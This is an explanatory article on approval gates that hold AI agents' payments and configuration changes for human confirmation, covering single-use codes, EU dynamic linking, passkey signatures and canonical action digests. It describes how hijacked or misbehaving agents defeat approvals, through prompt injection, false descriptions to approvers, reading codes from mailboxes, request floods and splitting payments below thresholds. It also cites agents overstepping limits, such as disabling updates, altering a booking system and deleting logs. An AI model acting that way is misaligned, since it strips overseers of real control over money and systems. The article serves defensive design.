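# Human approval of AI agents' payments and configuration changes: single-use codes, signed approvals and tamper-evident records

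## What is an approval gate, and what must it guarantee?

An approval gate is a control that holds an AI agent's proposed action until an authorised person confirms or refuses it. Organisations use gates for actions that move money or are hard to undo, above all payments and changes to computer configurations. Banks use a similar control when they ask a customer to confirm a transfer with a code or on a second device, as they often do. Approval gates are already common in agent systems. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a study of how approvals fail, cites a survey by Wang and colleagues which found that 15 of 21 agent systems in production rely on some form of approval at run time.

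An approval step can be very useful or almost useless. A person may click a button that has no effect on what happens next, or may approve the agent's description of one action while a different action goes ahead. The step's usefulness depends on details the approver rarely sees: where the request appears, who wrote it, exactly what the approval covers, and whether the same approval can be used twice.

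### Agents, tools and valid credentials

An AI agent is software in which an AI model, nowadays usually a large language model, works towards a goal over several steps and takes actions along the way. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by IMDA, Singapore's regulator for the information and media industries, acknowledges that there is no agreed stricter definition. A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions in ordinary software that send an email, edit a file or order a payment. The model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names the tool and fills in its parameters, and the software around the model carries out the call. A payment call would contain the payee, account number, amount, currency and a reference.

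When a bank or cloud platform receives a request with valid credentials, meaning the key or token that proves which account sent it, it executes the request. Credentials don't show whether the account's owner wants that particular request carried out, so an agent with valid credentials can still do the wrong thing.

Sometimes the cause is a simple error. IMDA lists calling the wrong tool, and calling the right tool with the wrong input, among the ordinary failures of agents. Sometimes the agent follows an instruction in a way its author did not intend. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security agency and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require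 reboots. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report of a real, more everyday case, in which an AI assistant modified a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant achieved what the user had asked for, but in a way that the user had not approved and the assistant could not reverse.

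An outsider can also take control of an agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent reads, and the model treats them as if its owner had given them. An attacker can also reach the agent through its tools. In one scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, and through that tool modifies contracts and approves payments. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted party that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The audit log looks normal because every entry is recorded under the agent's own identity.

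Payments and configuration changes are the usual cases for approval because a single call can do lasting damage. IMDA lists reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's risk, and its examples of steps that need a person are deleting a database and making a payment above a set amount. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation for agent developers from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, similarly lists financial approvals, bulk data operations and changes to access rights. Money that has left an account may be unrecoverable, and a configuration change can also destroy the records that would reveal the damage. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, somebody asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Rather than rely on a gate here, the six agencies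 advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. IMDA accepts agents in payment work but asks for human approval at the critical steps, and the services and protocols for agent payments have taken the same approach.

Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices. The agent proposes to pay a supplier 48,200 euros, using an account that replaced the supplier's old one in the company's records last week. The supplier may have changed banks, but it's also possible that a clerk mistyped a digit, a fraudster sent a convincing letter, or the agent took the number from a forged invoice. The finance manager has to approve or reject the payment, which looks the same in every case.

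### From proposal to record

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes the principle behind a gate as separating the ability to start an action from the authority to approve it. The agent can propose an action, but only the approver, who is a person, can approve it. A separate service, the executor, checks the approval, holds the credentials that the agent lacks, and carries out the action.

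First, the invoice agent proposes an action by sending its tool call to the gate. The agent has no direct route to the bank, because if it could bypass the gate, it could act without approval. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for agents that manage Kubernetes (software that runs applications across many servers), the agent can connect to the systems it manages only through the gateway. When the invoice agent's call arrives, the gate writes it out as a canonical action, which is the exact action with all its parameters in one fixed byte form, so that everyone who later computes a fingerprint of it gets the same result.

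A policy check then sorts the action by fixed rules. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway whose rules return allow, deny or challenge; the verdicts in the agent-control specification that Microsoft describes are allow, warn, deny and escalate. The rules can depend on the amount, the payee or where the action would take effect. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* lets an agent read anything in the live production system, requires approval before it changes anything there, and denies deletions outright, while most changes in the development environment go ahead without approval. The supplier payment would trigger two common rules, one for amounts above a threshold and one for recipients that the company has never paid before. IMDA recommends that organisations enforce approval in the system itself where they can. If "always ask before paying" is only written into the agent's instructions,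 the agent may forget it or an attacker may get past it.

The gate then pauses the action, stores the canonical action and gives the agent a reference number. In Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, the agent receives only this number, not the code, the text of the question or anything to sign. The wait may be long, and Cloudflare offers a form of approval that can stay open for months without keeping the agent running.

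Meanwhile, the approver sees an approval card, a screen that shows what will happen if they approve. For a configuration change, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* has the card show the requester, the rationale, the exact arguments and a dry-run diff, which previews what the change would alter. For the supplier payment, a useful card shows the payee, the full account number, the amount and a warning that the account is new.

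The approver can confirm, refuse or not respond. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* treats no response as a separate outcome and lets each organisation choose whether a timeout ends the action or keeps it on hold. Either choice is safe for a payment as long as silence never counts as consent. IMDA likewise says that the default should be to deny when the approval system fails or the human supervisor can't be reached.

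After a person approves the action, the executor checks the approval, marks it as used (called consumption) and carries out the stored action. It should not run whatever the agent sends the second time. In the gateway of Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that returns with different parameters gets an error and nothing runs. Finally, the gate records who approved what and when, ideally in a tamper-evident log, where later changes are possible but detectable.

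Sequence is a commercial service that lets customers automate movements of money. Schlacht's *Approving agent-initiated transfers* describes what happens when an agent starts a transfer. The transfer becomes pending, and the customer receives an approval link by text message and email. The link shows the transfer and the reason the agent gave, and the customer approves or denies it. If the customer doesn't answer within 24 hours, Sequence denies the request. Customers set the approval requirement separately for each API key, the credential that a program uses to connect. The requirement is on by default for new keys, but customers can keep another key without it for low-risk automations, so a transfer needs approval only if the agent's key requires it.

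OpenTrain is a marketplace where employers hire people to train AI models. According to OpenTrain AI's *Human Approvals (Co-Sign)*, when an agent asks to hire someone, fund a stage of work or release a payout, it gets the web response "202 Accepted", which means the request has been received but not yet carried out. A signed-in human then confirms it in OpenTrain's own app. Requests lapse after about 72 hours, and a refusal is final for that request. If the agent repeats a request, it gets the same pending approval back instead of creating a duplicate. Actions that move no money run at once. Ending a contract needs approval only if a stage is funded.

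Both services also give the agent the approval link so that it can show the link in the chat. This is harmless only if having the link is not enough to approve. OpenTrain requires a sign-in, which prevents the agent from approving with the link alone, as long as the agent cannot use the human's signed-in browser.

A working approval sequence does not prove that the person has any control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of approval steps that only record a click before an action the person could not alter. It requires that the person be able to stop or change the action (causal power) and to get the evidence needed to understand it before it takes effect (epistemic access). Organisations often fail to meet these conditions without noticing. The same work cites Green, who in 2022 compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers,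 and concluded that people generally cannot perform the functions those policies assign to them.

### Six terms from security engineering

Stronger gates rely on a few standard tools, most of them cryptographic.

- A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public function computes from a message of any length. Changing one character of the message changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second message with the same one. The hash of a canonical action is its action digest.
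- A shared-key authentication code is a short tag that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can check that the message is intact and came from a key holder. But every key holder can also make such tags, so an outsider cannot tell which of them did.
- A digital signature uses two keys. The private key makes the signature and stays with its owner; anyone can check the signature with the public key, and the public key is useless for making new ones.
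- A nonce is a value that a system uses only once. It keeps two otherwise identical approvals apart.
- A passkey is a private signing key that lives in a phone, computer or security key and serves one particular website or service. The owner typically unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. The device signs what the service sends it, but does not display it.
- An out-of-band channel is a path to the approver that avoids the system under suspicion. If the agent works in a chat window, a page that the gate sends straight to the approver's phone is out of band.

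### Seven properties of a sound approval

Kodathala and colleagues start from the criterion that an attacker who has taken over the agent must still be unable to produce the approval, and that the approval must name the exact action the executor then carries out. To make this testable, they define the agent's reach as its memory, every tool it can call, every surface it reads or writes (including the chat with its owner), the machine it runs on and any credentials stored there. They assume that an attacker controls all of it, and derive seven properties from the criterion on that basis.

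1. Agent independence. Nothing within the agent's reach can read, forge, answer, cover up or replay the approval. Location decides this, whatever the type of factor. A passkey on the agent's own machine gives no independence, and neither does a single-use code (a short code that works once and for a limited time) if the agent can read the secret that generates it.
2. Binding. An approval is valid for one exact action and no other. If the finance manager approved action a, the executor may run an action a′ only when their digests match, h(a′) = h(a). A different account number gives a different digest, and the approval no longer fits. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for checking approvals quickly, draws the same line for tools: permission to use a tool is no approval of every request that passes through it, and a changed file or destination needs a fresh approval.
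3. Freshness and single use. Each approval carries a nonce and an expiry time, and causes at most one execution. Otherwise a retry after a network fault could pay the supplier twice.
4. Faithful display. Trusted software composes the card from the canonical action, and two different actions never produce the same card. The agent's own explanation may appear in one region, with a label that marks it as untrusted.
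5. Third-party verifiability. An auditor who holds only the approver's public key can check that the approver's device signed this digest. Whether the approver also saw the right card is a stronger claim, and it holds only if the page that displayed the card was honest.
6. Limited scope of standing permissions. A standing permission is an approval that covers later, similar actions. Each of those actions must match everything the approver accepted, except for fields that the permission expressly leaves open within a bound, and the permission has a maximum number of uses and an end date. In the authors' gateway the amount can vary up to a cap, while the recipient and the account never can. A permission for this supplier from last month would therefore not cover the new account.
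7. Resistance to floods of requests. An agent must not be able to get a yes by asking often enough. The gateway allows one open card per session and three per user, merges identical requests, and locks out a requester after three refusals.

Kodathala and colleagues do not claim that their cryptography is new, and several earlier designs already tie an approval to a digest. Their contribution is to test the parts of the design separately, which shows that some give stronger guarantees than others. Software can enforce binding and single use, and they proved both for a model of their gateway with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols. Their proof that whatever runs is what the person approved also assumes that the approver decides from the trusted part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation. Flood limits only make flooding less likely to succeed. In simulations, it succeeded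 every time without limits and in 45 to 60 per cent of trials with them. The approver in those trials was a program with assumed error rates, and the study tested no people. The results therefore indicate which designs are vulnerable, but they are little help in estimating how often an attack would succeed against a real finance manager.

### A "yes" in the agent's own chat

The simplest approval is a question in the conversation. For example, the agent writes, "Ready to pay the supplier's invoice for 48,200 euros. Reply yes to continue," and the finance manager types "yes".

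Approval in the chat is not independent, because the agent has access to the chat. The agent writes the question, and anyone who can post in that channel can answer it. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which Shapira and colleagues attacked live agents. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both times the same person, who was not its owner, confirmed in the same conversation.

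Binding also fails, because neither the question nor the manager's "yes" included the account number, so the manager approved only a description of the payment. In the formal comparison by Kodathala and colleagues, approval in the chat fails both independence and binding. It meets the single-use requirement only because their version has a gateway behind the chat that counts each approval once. A plain chat has no such counter and no expiry, so a "yes" given on Monday could still be taken as approval on Thursday.

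A yes in chat also fails to guarantee the remaining properties. The agent writes what the manager sees, so the manager won't learn that the account is new unless the agent mentions it. An auditor has no signature to check, and the chat transcript proves only that somebody typed "yes". The yes has no stated limits, so the agent could later treat it as covering "supplier payments" in general. Nothing in the chat itself stops the agent from asking again after a no.

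A chat confirmation can still catch a misunderstanding before it leads to a payment, but only if the agent is working properly and describes the action correctly.

### What a gate leaves uncovered

A gate with all seven properties guarantees that the action that runs is one an authorised person approved, but not that the approval was wise. Kodathala and colleagues place outside their scope a person who knowingly approves a harmful action that the card displays accurately. The gate also cannot protect a person who has been deceived by other means. If a forged letter on the supplier's letterhead has convinced the finance manager that the new account is genuine, the card shows the new account number accurately, the signature is valid, the executor pays exactly what she approved, and the company loses the money. Only a check against an independent source, such as a call to a telephone number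 the company had on file before last week, would have helped.

A gate also does not cover actions that the policy allows without approval. In experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, two kinds of attack succeeded against every design for this reason. One split a payment into pieces that were each below the approval threshold. This always worked when the policy checked payments only one by one, but never when it also checked their total over a period of time. The other attack changed stored memory, which the policy allowed without approval because the agent claimed a user had requested the change. Both problems have to be fixed in the policy, since a better card or a stronger signature would not have stopped either attack.

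The supplier payment has this kind of gap. Someone or something changed the supplier's account number last week. If the company's policy treats edits to supplier records as routine data entry, no approval card appeared for that change, and the first card appears only when the payment comes up, after the decisive step.

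## What does a single-use, time-limited code prove?

An approval gate can use the kind of six-digit code that banks use to confirm online payments. The gate holds the supplier payment of 48,200 euros, asks the finance manager for a code, and releases the payment when the correct one arrives. A correct code is evidence that somebody had a particular secret, or the phone that received a particular message, at about that time. It doesn't show which payment that person had in mind. Banks dealt with this by making the code depend on the payment, which also works for agents. Agents add another problem, because those that handle someone's email and messages can often read the codes.

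### How an authenticator app makes a code

An authenticator app and the server that checks its codes hold the same secret key. Each can compute the next code without contacting the other, and the server accepts a code that matches its own result. M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues (2005), in *HOTP*, specified the counter-based version, known as RFC 4226:

HOTP(K, C) = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, C))

K is the secret key, at least 128 bits long, and C is a counter that both sides keep. HMAC-SHA-1 is a shared-key authentication code. Its 20-byte output is too long for a person to type, so the Truncate step cuts it down to six digits or a few more. The specification includes test values for programmers to check their work against. With the text "12345678901234567890" as the key and a counter of 1, the calculation runs as follows.

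1. HMAC-SHA-1 gives 75a48a19d4cbe100644e8ac1397eea747a2d33ab, where every two characters stand for one byte.
2. The last byte is ab. Its second half, b, means 11, so the code comes from the four bytes that start at byte 11, counting from zero.
3. Those bytes are c1 39 7e ea. Setting the very first bit to zero turns c1 into 41, and 41397eea is 1,094,287,082 in ordinary decimal notation.
4. The last six digits are the code: 287082.

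According to the security analysis by M'Raihi and colleagues, someone who has seen many earlier codes can hardly do better than guess the next one at random. An agent that has seen all of last year's codes but lacks the key therefore gains almost nothing from them.

The app's counter advances whenever the manager asks for a code, but the server's advances only when it accepts one, so an unused code leaves the app's counter ahead. The server therefore also checks the next few counter values. A counter-based code has no expiry time, so if the manager writes one down on Monday and generates no others, it will still approve a payment on Thursday.

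M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, removed this weakness by replacing the counter with the time. Their algorithm, RFC 6238, counts the 30-second steps since a fixed starting point, normally the beginning of 1970:

T = ⌊(current time − T₀) / 30 seconds⌋

The app then computes HOTP(K, T). At 59 seconds after the start, T is 1, so the input is the same as in the example above. The published eight-digit test value for that moment is 94287082, and its last six digits are the same 287082. One second later, T becomes 2 and the code changes.

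The app shows the same code throughout each 30-second step, so the server must keep a record of the codes it has accepted and reject them if they are used again. An approver with two payments to confirm must therefore wait for the next step to confirm the second. Clocks also drift, and a code typed at the end of one step may arrive in the next, so a server can allow for this by accepting slightly older codes. In an example from M'Raihi and colleagues, the server accepts the current code and the two before it, so a code can be up to about 89 seconds old. For network delay alone, they recommend allowing at most one extra step.

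### Codes sent to a phone

A gate can also work without a shared key by generating a random code, sending it to the approver's phone, and waiting for the approver to type it in. A correct code then shows only that someone could read what arrived on the phone.

NIST, the United States standards institute, updated its rules for single-use codes in July 2025 in SP 800-63B-4. The rules are for logging in, but they are also a sensible minimum for approvals. Its chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires at least six random digits. The user must complete the process within 10 minutes, and the server must accept each code only once. The server must also limit failed attempts if the code is shorter than 64 bits. Six digits are about 20 bits, so this limit applies to any code a person would want to type.

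The channel used to send a code matters as much as the code itself. NIST prohibits sending codes by email and restricts sending them by text message or voice call over the telephone network. A service that uses the telephone network has to offer an alternative and should check for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change, before sending a code.

An approval request may stay open much longer than the ten minutes a code lasts. Sequence gives its customers 24 hours to answer, and OpenTrain about 72. If the gate sent the code when the agent proposed the payment, the code would usually expire before the manager looked at it. Extending its life to three days would give a thief three days to use it. The gate can instead keep the request pending and generate the code only when the manager opens the request.

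### The odds of a lucky guess

A six-digit code has only a million possible values, so the server has to limit guessing. M'Raihi and colleagues approximate an attacker's chance of success as

P = s × v / 10ᵈ

where s is the number of codes the server would accept at that moment, v is the number of attempts and d is the number of digits. If the server accepts three time-based codes at once and allows five attempts, P = 3 × 5 / 1,000,000, or 15 in a million. With eight digits the chance falls to 15 in 100 million.

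This calculation assumes that the number of attempts is limited. An agent can keep sending requests, so a gate that allowed five attempts per request, with no limit per approver, would give it five more guesses each time. The chance of at least one correct guess would be about 1.5 per cent after 1,000 requests and almost 14 per cent after 10,000. The server should therefore count failures per approver across all requests. NIST requires that generating a new code not reset the count of failures. M'Raihi and colleagues also require a lockout to apply across sessions. As an alternative to a lockout, they suggest growing delays, with a wait of 5 seconds after the first failure, 10 after the second and so on.

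Avatier's *NIST & Compliance*, a software vendor's summary, gives NIST's limit as 100 consecutive failed attempts. By the formula above, 100 attempts at a single valid code would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. A payment gate can set a much stricter limit, because an approver who mistypes five codes can ask a colleague for help.

If the agent can submit codes itself, it could send enough wrong ones to reach a strict limit on attempts and lock the manager out of her own approvals. Accepting codes only on a page that the agent cannot reach is safer and also prevents it from guessing.

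### From printed lists to codes that depend on the payment

For the first transaction codes, a bank gave each customer a printed list, typically of 50 codes, and the customer used up one per transfer. Any unused code worked for any transfer, so a fraudster who tricked a customer into revealing one could use it for his own transfer. Banks responded by numbering the codes and asking for a particular one, which made a randomly stolen code almost useless.

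Numbering the codes did not help when the customer's computer was infected. Malicious software could wait until she entered a transfer, send the bank a different payee and amount, and pass on the code she typed, believing it was for her own payment. A hijacked agent is in the same position between the finance manager and the bank. In 2012 the EU's cyber security agency advised banks to assume that every customer's computer was infected, and Kodathala and colleagues make a similar assumption about agents. Since September 2019 EU rules have barred banks from using numbered lists of codes.

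Some banks began texting customers the payee and amount along with the code, so that a customer can compare the details on her phone with what she meant to pay. This moves the display off the infected computer, but relies on the phone and the telephone network being secure.

German and Austrian banks introduced a separate device, the chipTAN generator. The customer puts her bank card into it and holds it against a flickering pattern on the computer screen, which transmits the payment details. The device shows these details on its own display. After she confirms them, it calculates a code from the details and a secret in the card. If software on the computer later changes the account number, the code no longer matches the payment.

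Card readers like those Barclays began issuing in Britain in 2007 do the same with a keypad. They can produce a code for logging in or a response to a number that the bank displays. In signing mode, the customer also types in the amount and the payee's account number. Once she has entered the correct PIN, the card uses its secret key to produce a cryptogram, a value that only this card and the bank can compute. The reader hashes the payment details with the cryptogram as the key and shortens the result to a number she can copy. The bank repeats the calculation with the payment details it received and compares the two numbers.

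These devices also exposed two design mistakes that an approval gate could repeat. Some early readers used overlapping calculations for their different modes, so a number that a customer generated for a supposed test could also be valid for a real operation. A gate should keep purposes separate, so that a code for logging in to the company's dashboard never works as approval for a payment. When a customer approved a file of many transfers with ChipTAN, the device showed only the number of transfers and their total, so the customer could not see whether an account number had been changed.

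### Dynamic linking under European law

The principle behind these devices became EU law as "dynamic linking" in Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). The article, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, applies to remote electronic payments and sets the following requirements.

- The payer is made aware of the amount and the payee.
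- The authentication code is specific to the amount and the payee that the payer agreed to.
- The code that the payment provider accepts corresponds to the original amount and the identity of the original payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

The law doesn't prescribe a technique, and according to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the payer's device doesn't need to compute the code. A provider can therefore generate a random code on its server, store it with one payment, and accept it only for that payment. A random code stored this way protects against changes to the payment as well as a computed code does, as long as the server's records are intact.

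For the finance manager, the effect depends on what changes after she receives her code. The table compares a plain code, a code linked only to the amount and payee (the legal minimum), and an approval bound to the digest of the whole action.

| Change after the code is issued | Plain code | Code linked to amount and payee | Approval bound to the action digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,200 euros becomes 84,200 | still valid | invalid | invalid |
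| The money goes to a different payee's account | still valid | invalid | invalid |
| The invoice reference changes | still valid | may still be valid | invalid |
| The payment comes out of another company account | still valid | may still be valid | invalid |
| The agent sends the same payment again | refused, already used | refused, already used | refused, already used |

None of the three helps if the account number was already wrong when the gate issued the code, as it may be in the running example. The law's first requirement, that the payer knows the amount and payee, gives the manager a chance to notice the error, but only if she sees the account number and has something to compare it with. A card reader on which she types the number herself helps if she copies it from the contract or an old invoice, but not if she copies it from the agent's message, because then she only confirms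 what the agent wrote.

Batches are a weak point in the law, as they were in chipTAN. In an answer on the subject, the EBA quotes Article 5(3), which ties the code for a batch to the total amount and the specified payees. A batch file may contain thousands of account numbers, according to the question the EBA was answering. An agent could move 10,000 euros from one listed supplier to another without changing the total or the list of payees. A gate that hashes the complete file would detect the change, but the manager would still need a readable summary.

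Amount and payee describe most bank transfers well, but they leave out much of what agents do. A firewall change, for example, has neither. Kodathala and colleagues tested a version of their gateway that bound the approval to every parameter but showed the approver only the payee and amount. With an agent that described its actions honestly, 20 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 6 per cent when the screen showed everything. The reduced screen did not show changes such as an extra email recipient or altered message text. The approver was again a program with assumed error rates.

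### Why plain codes are weak against agents

An authenticator app shows a six-digit code but doesn't describe the action it will approve. When the invoice agent asks for "your code to pay the supplier", the manager relies on the agent's description of what she is approving. If an attacker controls the agent, that description can be false, and the code she enters will still be valid.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated this with AgentDojo, a public collection of tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. In all 609 combinations of a user's task and an injected action, they had the agent claim to be carrying out the user's task. The approver was a program that compared the description it received with that task. With single-use codes, 54 per cent of the attacks succeeded (95 per cent confidence interval 42 to 65), the same number as with an approval card written by the agent. When trusted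 software wrote the card from the actual action, 3 per cent succeeded, all of them actions that the policy allowed without asking for approval.

The approver in this comparison made no careless mistakes, so more attention would not have helped it. The code failed because it added no information about the action. The percentages depend on the mix of tasks in AgentDojo and don't predict how often a finance manager would fall for a false description.

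A plain code also doesn't prevent an agent from changing the parameters after approval. In the scripted attacks by Kodathala and colleagues, this worked every time with a plain code, but never against the designs that bound the approval to the action.

Even a code with a perfect description proves nothing if the agent can obtain it without the manager. An invoice agent usually has access to a mailbox, because invoices arrive by email. If the gate sends its codes to the same mailbox, the agent can request a payment, read the code and enter it. Text messages have the same problem when the phone forwards them to a computer the agent uses. With an authenticator app, the agent may be able to find the key, for example in a setup image saved among someone's files or in a password manager it can open, and then compute every future code. An agent may do any of this without being under attack, because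 it may treat a code in the inbox as one more piece of information it needs to finish its task.

NIST treats two channels that end on the same device as separate only if the device doesn't leak information from one to the other without the user's participation. NIST wrote that condition for devices on which a person reads the messages. An agent that can read the screen or the notifications violates the condition even if the phone is working correctly.

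The damage goes beyond the payment, because the record will show that the manager approved it. If no code were required, an investigator would at least start by examining the agent.

Some services ask the approver to type the code into the chat with the agent. The agent then receives a valid code before the gate does and can use it for a different request. This method fails binding and independence, just as a "yes" in the chat does, and the formal analysis by Kodathala and colleagues covers it. Entering the code on the gate's own page, from a device that the agent doesn't control, avoids this problem.

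### What speaks for codes

Codes remain popular for practical reasons. M'Raihi, Bellare and their co-authors designed theirs to run on cheap hardware with a minimal display and no keypad, and even on a phone's SIM card. The approver needs no particular phone, no data connection and no software on the computer where she enters the code. She can also read a code over the telephone to a colleague who is authorised to enter it, provided that she made the call herself. Printed codes work without electricity, and NIST still accepts them with the same requirements of at least six digits and single use. Today, people typically use them to regain access after losing another device.

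Typing a code is also more deliberate than tapping a button. Some login systems used to show a number on two screens and ask the user to tap "approve" if the numbers matched. NIST no longer accepts this method, because people tended to approve without comparing the numbers, and some gave in to a flood of requests just to make them stop. The user now has to transfer the code from one device to the other. This makes accidental approval hard, but it doesn't ensure that the person has read what the code is for. It also may not help against floods of requests. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, flooding succeeded slightly more often with codes than with other designs, in 65 to 70 per cent of trials with limits in place, because relaying the code added another prompt. However, the simulated approver didn't tire of typing, and the effort may well deter real people from approving repeated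 requests.

The strongest argument is that a code can be bound to the action after all. The simplest way needs no special device. When the manager opens the request, the gate generates a random code, stores it with the action digest and sends both the code and the payment details to her phone:

> Pay 48,200.00 EUR to the supplier's account ending 7731, first payment to this account. Code 604 918, valid for 10 minutes.

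The gate's trusted software writes this message, and the agent has no access to the phone. The manager enters the code on the gate's page, and the executor accepts it once, for the stored payment only. A real message should give the full account number, because many accounts share the same last four digits.

Alternatively, a device can compute the code from the action. The 2005 specification by M'Raihi and colleagues mentions an optional data field as a possible extension, HOTP(K, C, Data). They had identity details or the time in mind, but a gate could use the field for the action digest. The approver's device would then need to receive and display the action, as a chipTAN generator does. Because the code would still be short, a code for one payment would have a one-in-a-million chance of fitting any other given payment, far higher than for a full digest. The agent cannot search for a matching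 payment in advance because it doesn't know the key, and the limit on attempts keeps the risk small.

### What a shared secret cannot prove to an outsider

Suppose the finance manager denies approving the payment. The company's log shows that the gate accepted the code 287082 at 14:07. An auditor needs the secret key to check the code, and the company's server has a copy. Anyone with access to that copy could have computed the same six digits, before or after the payment. The auditor can confirm that the code is correct for that key and time, but can't tell whether it came from the manager's phone or the server. A random code sent by text message is even weaker evidence, because only the company's own record of sending it links it to the manager.

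Binding the code to the payment doesn't change this, because the bank can compute every code that a customer's chipTAN generator or card reader can. In the formal analysis by Kodathala and colleagues, when a shared-key code replaced the approver's signature, only proof to a third party failed, while binding, single use and independence from the agent still held.

The server's copy of the key is also a target. A server can store printed codes as hashes, which NIST requires, because it only needs to recognise a code when it arrives. For codes from an app, it needs the actual key to repeat the calculation. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend encrypting the keys in tamper-resistant hardware and decrypting each one only while it is in use. They also describe systems that derive all users' keys from a single master key. This leaves fewer secrets to store, but anyone who steals the master key can produce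 valid codes for every approver in the company.

Inside one company this may be an acceptable risk, particularly if the payments are small and the people who run the gate cannot start payments themselves. It is harder to accept between a bank and its customer, or wherever whoever keeps the log might later be a party to the dispute. A passkey avoids the problem because the server never receives the private key.

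## How does a signature tie a person to one exact action?

An auditor can check a passkey signature, but engineers designed passkeys for logging in, and a login signature shows only that someone was able to use the key. For the signature to show approval of 48,200 euros for one particular account, the gate has to include the amount and the account in the data that the finance manager's phone signs.

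### One payment, one spelling

The gate first writes the payment as a canonical action, because a hash depends on the exact characters in the text. Many agent tools take their parameters as JSON, a text format that pairs each parameter's name with its value. JSON allows parameters in any order, extra spaces and several ways of writing a number, so 48,200 can appear as 48200, 48200.00 or 4.82e4. A program reads all three as the same number, but a hash function returns an unrelated digest for each. If the gate hashed one version and the executor another, the executor would reject a payment that the manager had approved.

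The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, an internet specification from 2020 known as RFC 8785, removes this freedom. It sorts the parameters by name, drops optional spaces and prescribes one way of writing each number and special character. The supplier payment becomes a single line (with a dummy account number here):

```
{"account":"XX00123456789012347731","amount":"48200.00","currency":"EUR","from":"operating-01","payee":"Example Supplies","reference":"INV-2291","tool":"pay"}
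```

The amount is in quotation marks, so RFC 8785 treats it as text and leaves its content unchanged. It would turn the numbers 48200.00 and 4.82e4 into 48200, but it treats "48200.00" and "48,200.00" as different values. The gate therefore also needs its own rules for each kind of parameter. The gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues converts email addresses to lower case, writes out file paths in full and stores a command as a list of separate words. It refuses parameters that aren't in a tool's definition and allows only one amount and one currency per call. Fatmi's *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer between agents and their tools, proposes a broader goal, that all actions with the same meaning should get an identical form, whatever software the agent uses. This is harder for shell commands than for payments, since two very different commands can have the same effect.

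*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that lets agents use passwords and keys without holding them. It points out that a sloppy encoding can defeat an approval even if the hash function is perfect. The same action may produce different bytes on the approver's device and at the executor, as with the three spellings of 48,200. Worse, two different actions may produce the same bytes. If a program simply joined the invoice number and the amount, invoice 12 for 3,400 euros and invoice 1 for 23,400 euros would both become "123400", and an approval of one would also work for the other.

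Mismatched spellings occur in practice. Kodathala and colleagues report that the Agent Governance Toolkit, Microsoft's software for controlling agents, writes decimal numbers as the Python programming language does, for example 48200.0 instead of 48200, the format RFC 8785 specifies. A checking program written in another language would therefore compute a different hash for three of five sample numbers. The toolkit's documentation discloses this mismatch, which causes approvals to be refused but never produces a false match.

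### From the payment to the fingerprint

With the canonical action in hand, the gate of Kodathala and colleagues carries out the approval as follows.

1. It stores the canonical action and computes its SHA-256 hash, a 32-byte action digest h. It gives the request an approval identifier and a fresh nonce, and the agent learns only the identifier.
2. It prepares a challenge, the value that a service sends to a passkey for signing. For a login this would be a random number. Here it is a hash of the details of the request:

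   c = SHA-256(JCS({purpose, h, approval identifier, nonce, g}))

JCS is the canonical form defined in RFC 8785. The value g is empty unless the manager ticks "allow similar", in which case it is the digest of the standing permission. The manager opens the approval page on her phone. The page comes directly from the gate, which composes the card from the stored action. When she confirms with her fingerprint, the phone signs a hash of the "client data" together with data from its passkey software. The client data contains the challenge c and the page's address, both added by the browser. The passkey data records whether somebody touched the device and whether it verified that person. The gate checks the signature against the manager's public key. It also checks that it issued the challenge, that the page's address is its own and that the phone verified the user. It keeps the signed data as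 an approval receipt. When the agent returns with the identifier, the gate marks the approval as used and executes the action it stored at the start.

The phone signs data that contains a hash of the client data. The client data contains the challenge c, which depends on h, and h depends on every character of the payment. An auditor with the receipt and the canonical action can recompute these values. If the account number differed by one digit, the recomputed challenge wouldn't match the signed one.

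The challenge includes a purpose label so that a login signature can't be used as an approval. Some early card readers allowed this kind of mix-up. The challenge is also a canonical JSON object, so its parts can't run together the way the invoice number and amount above can.

In step 6 the gate could also accept a resubmitted action and compare its digest with h. Running the stored copy is simpler because it needs no comparison that a later programmer could forget. Kodathala and colleagues provide a second mode for when the gate can't execute the action itself, for example because another system holds the credentials. The gate issues a short-lived signed token that names the digest, the receiving system and an expiry time, and the receiving system does the check.

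All this takes almost no computing time. On a laptop, the gateway took about 3.4 milliseconds to verify a passkey approval, and an offline check of a receipt took about a seventh of a millisecond.

### What else belongs under the signature

A digest, an identifier and a nonce may be enough inside one company's gate. A bank, customer or auditor who relies on the approval later also needs to know which rules applied and whom the approval was meant for. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) specifies these details for a format called the EP receipt, named after the EMILIA Protocol from Schrock's employer.

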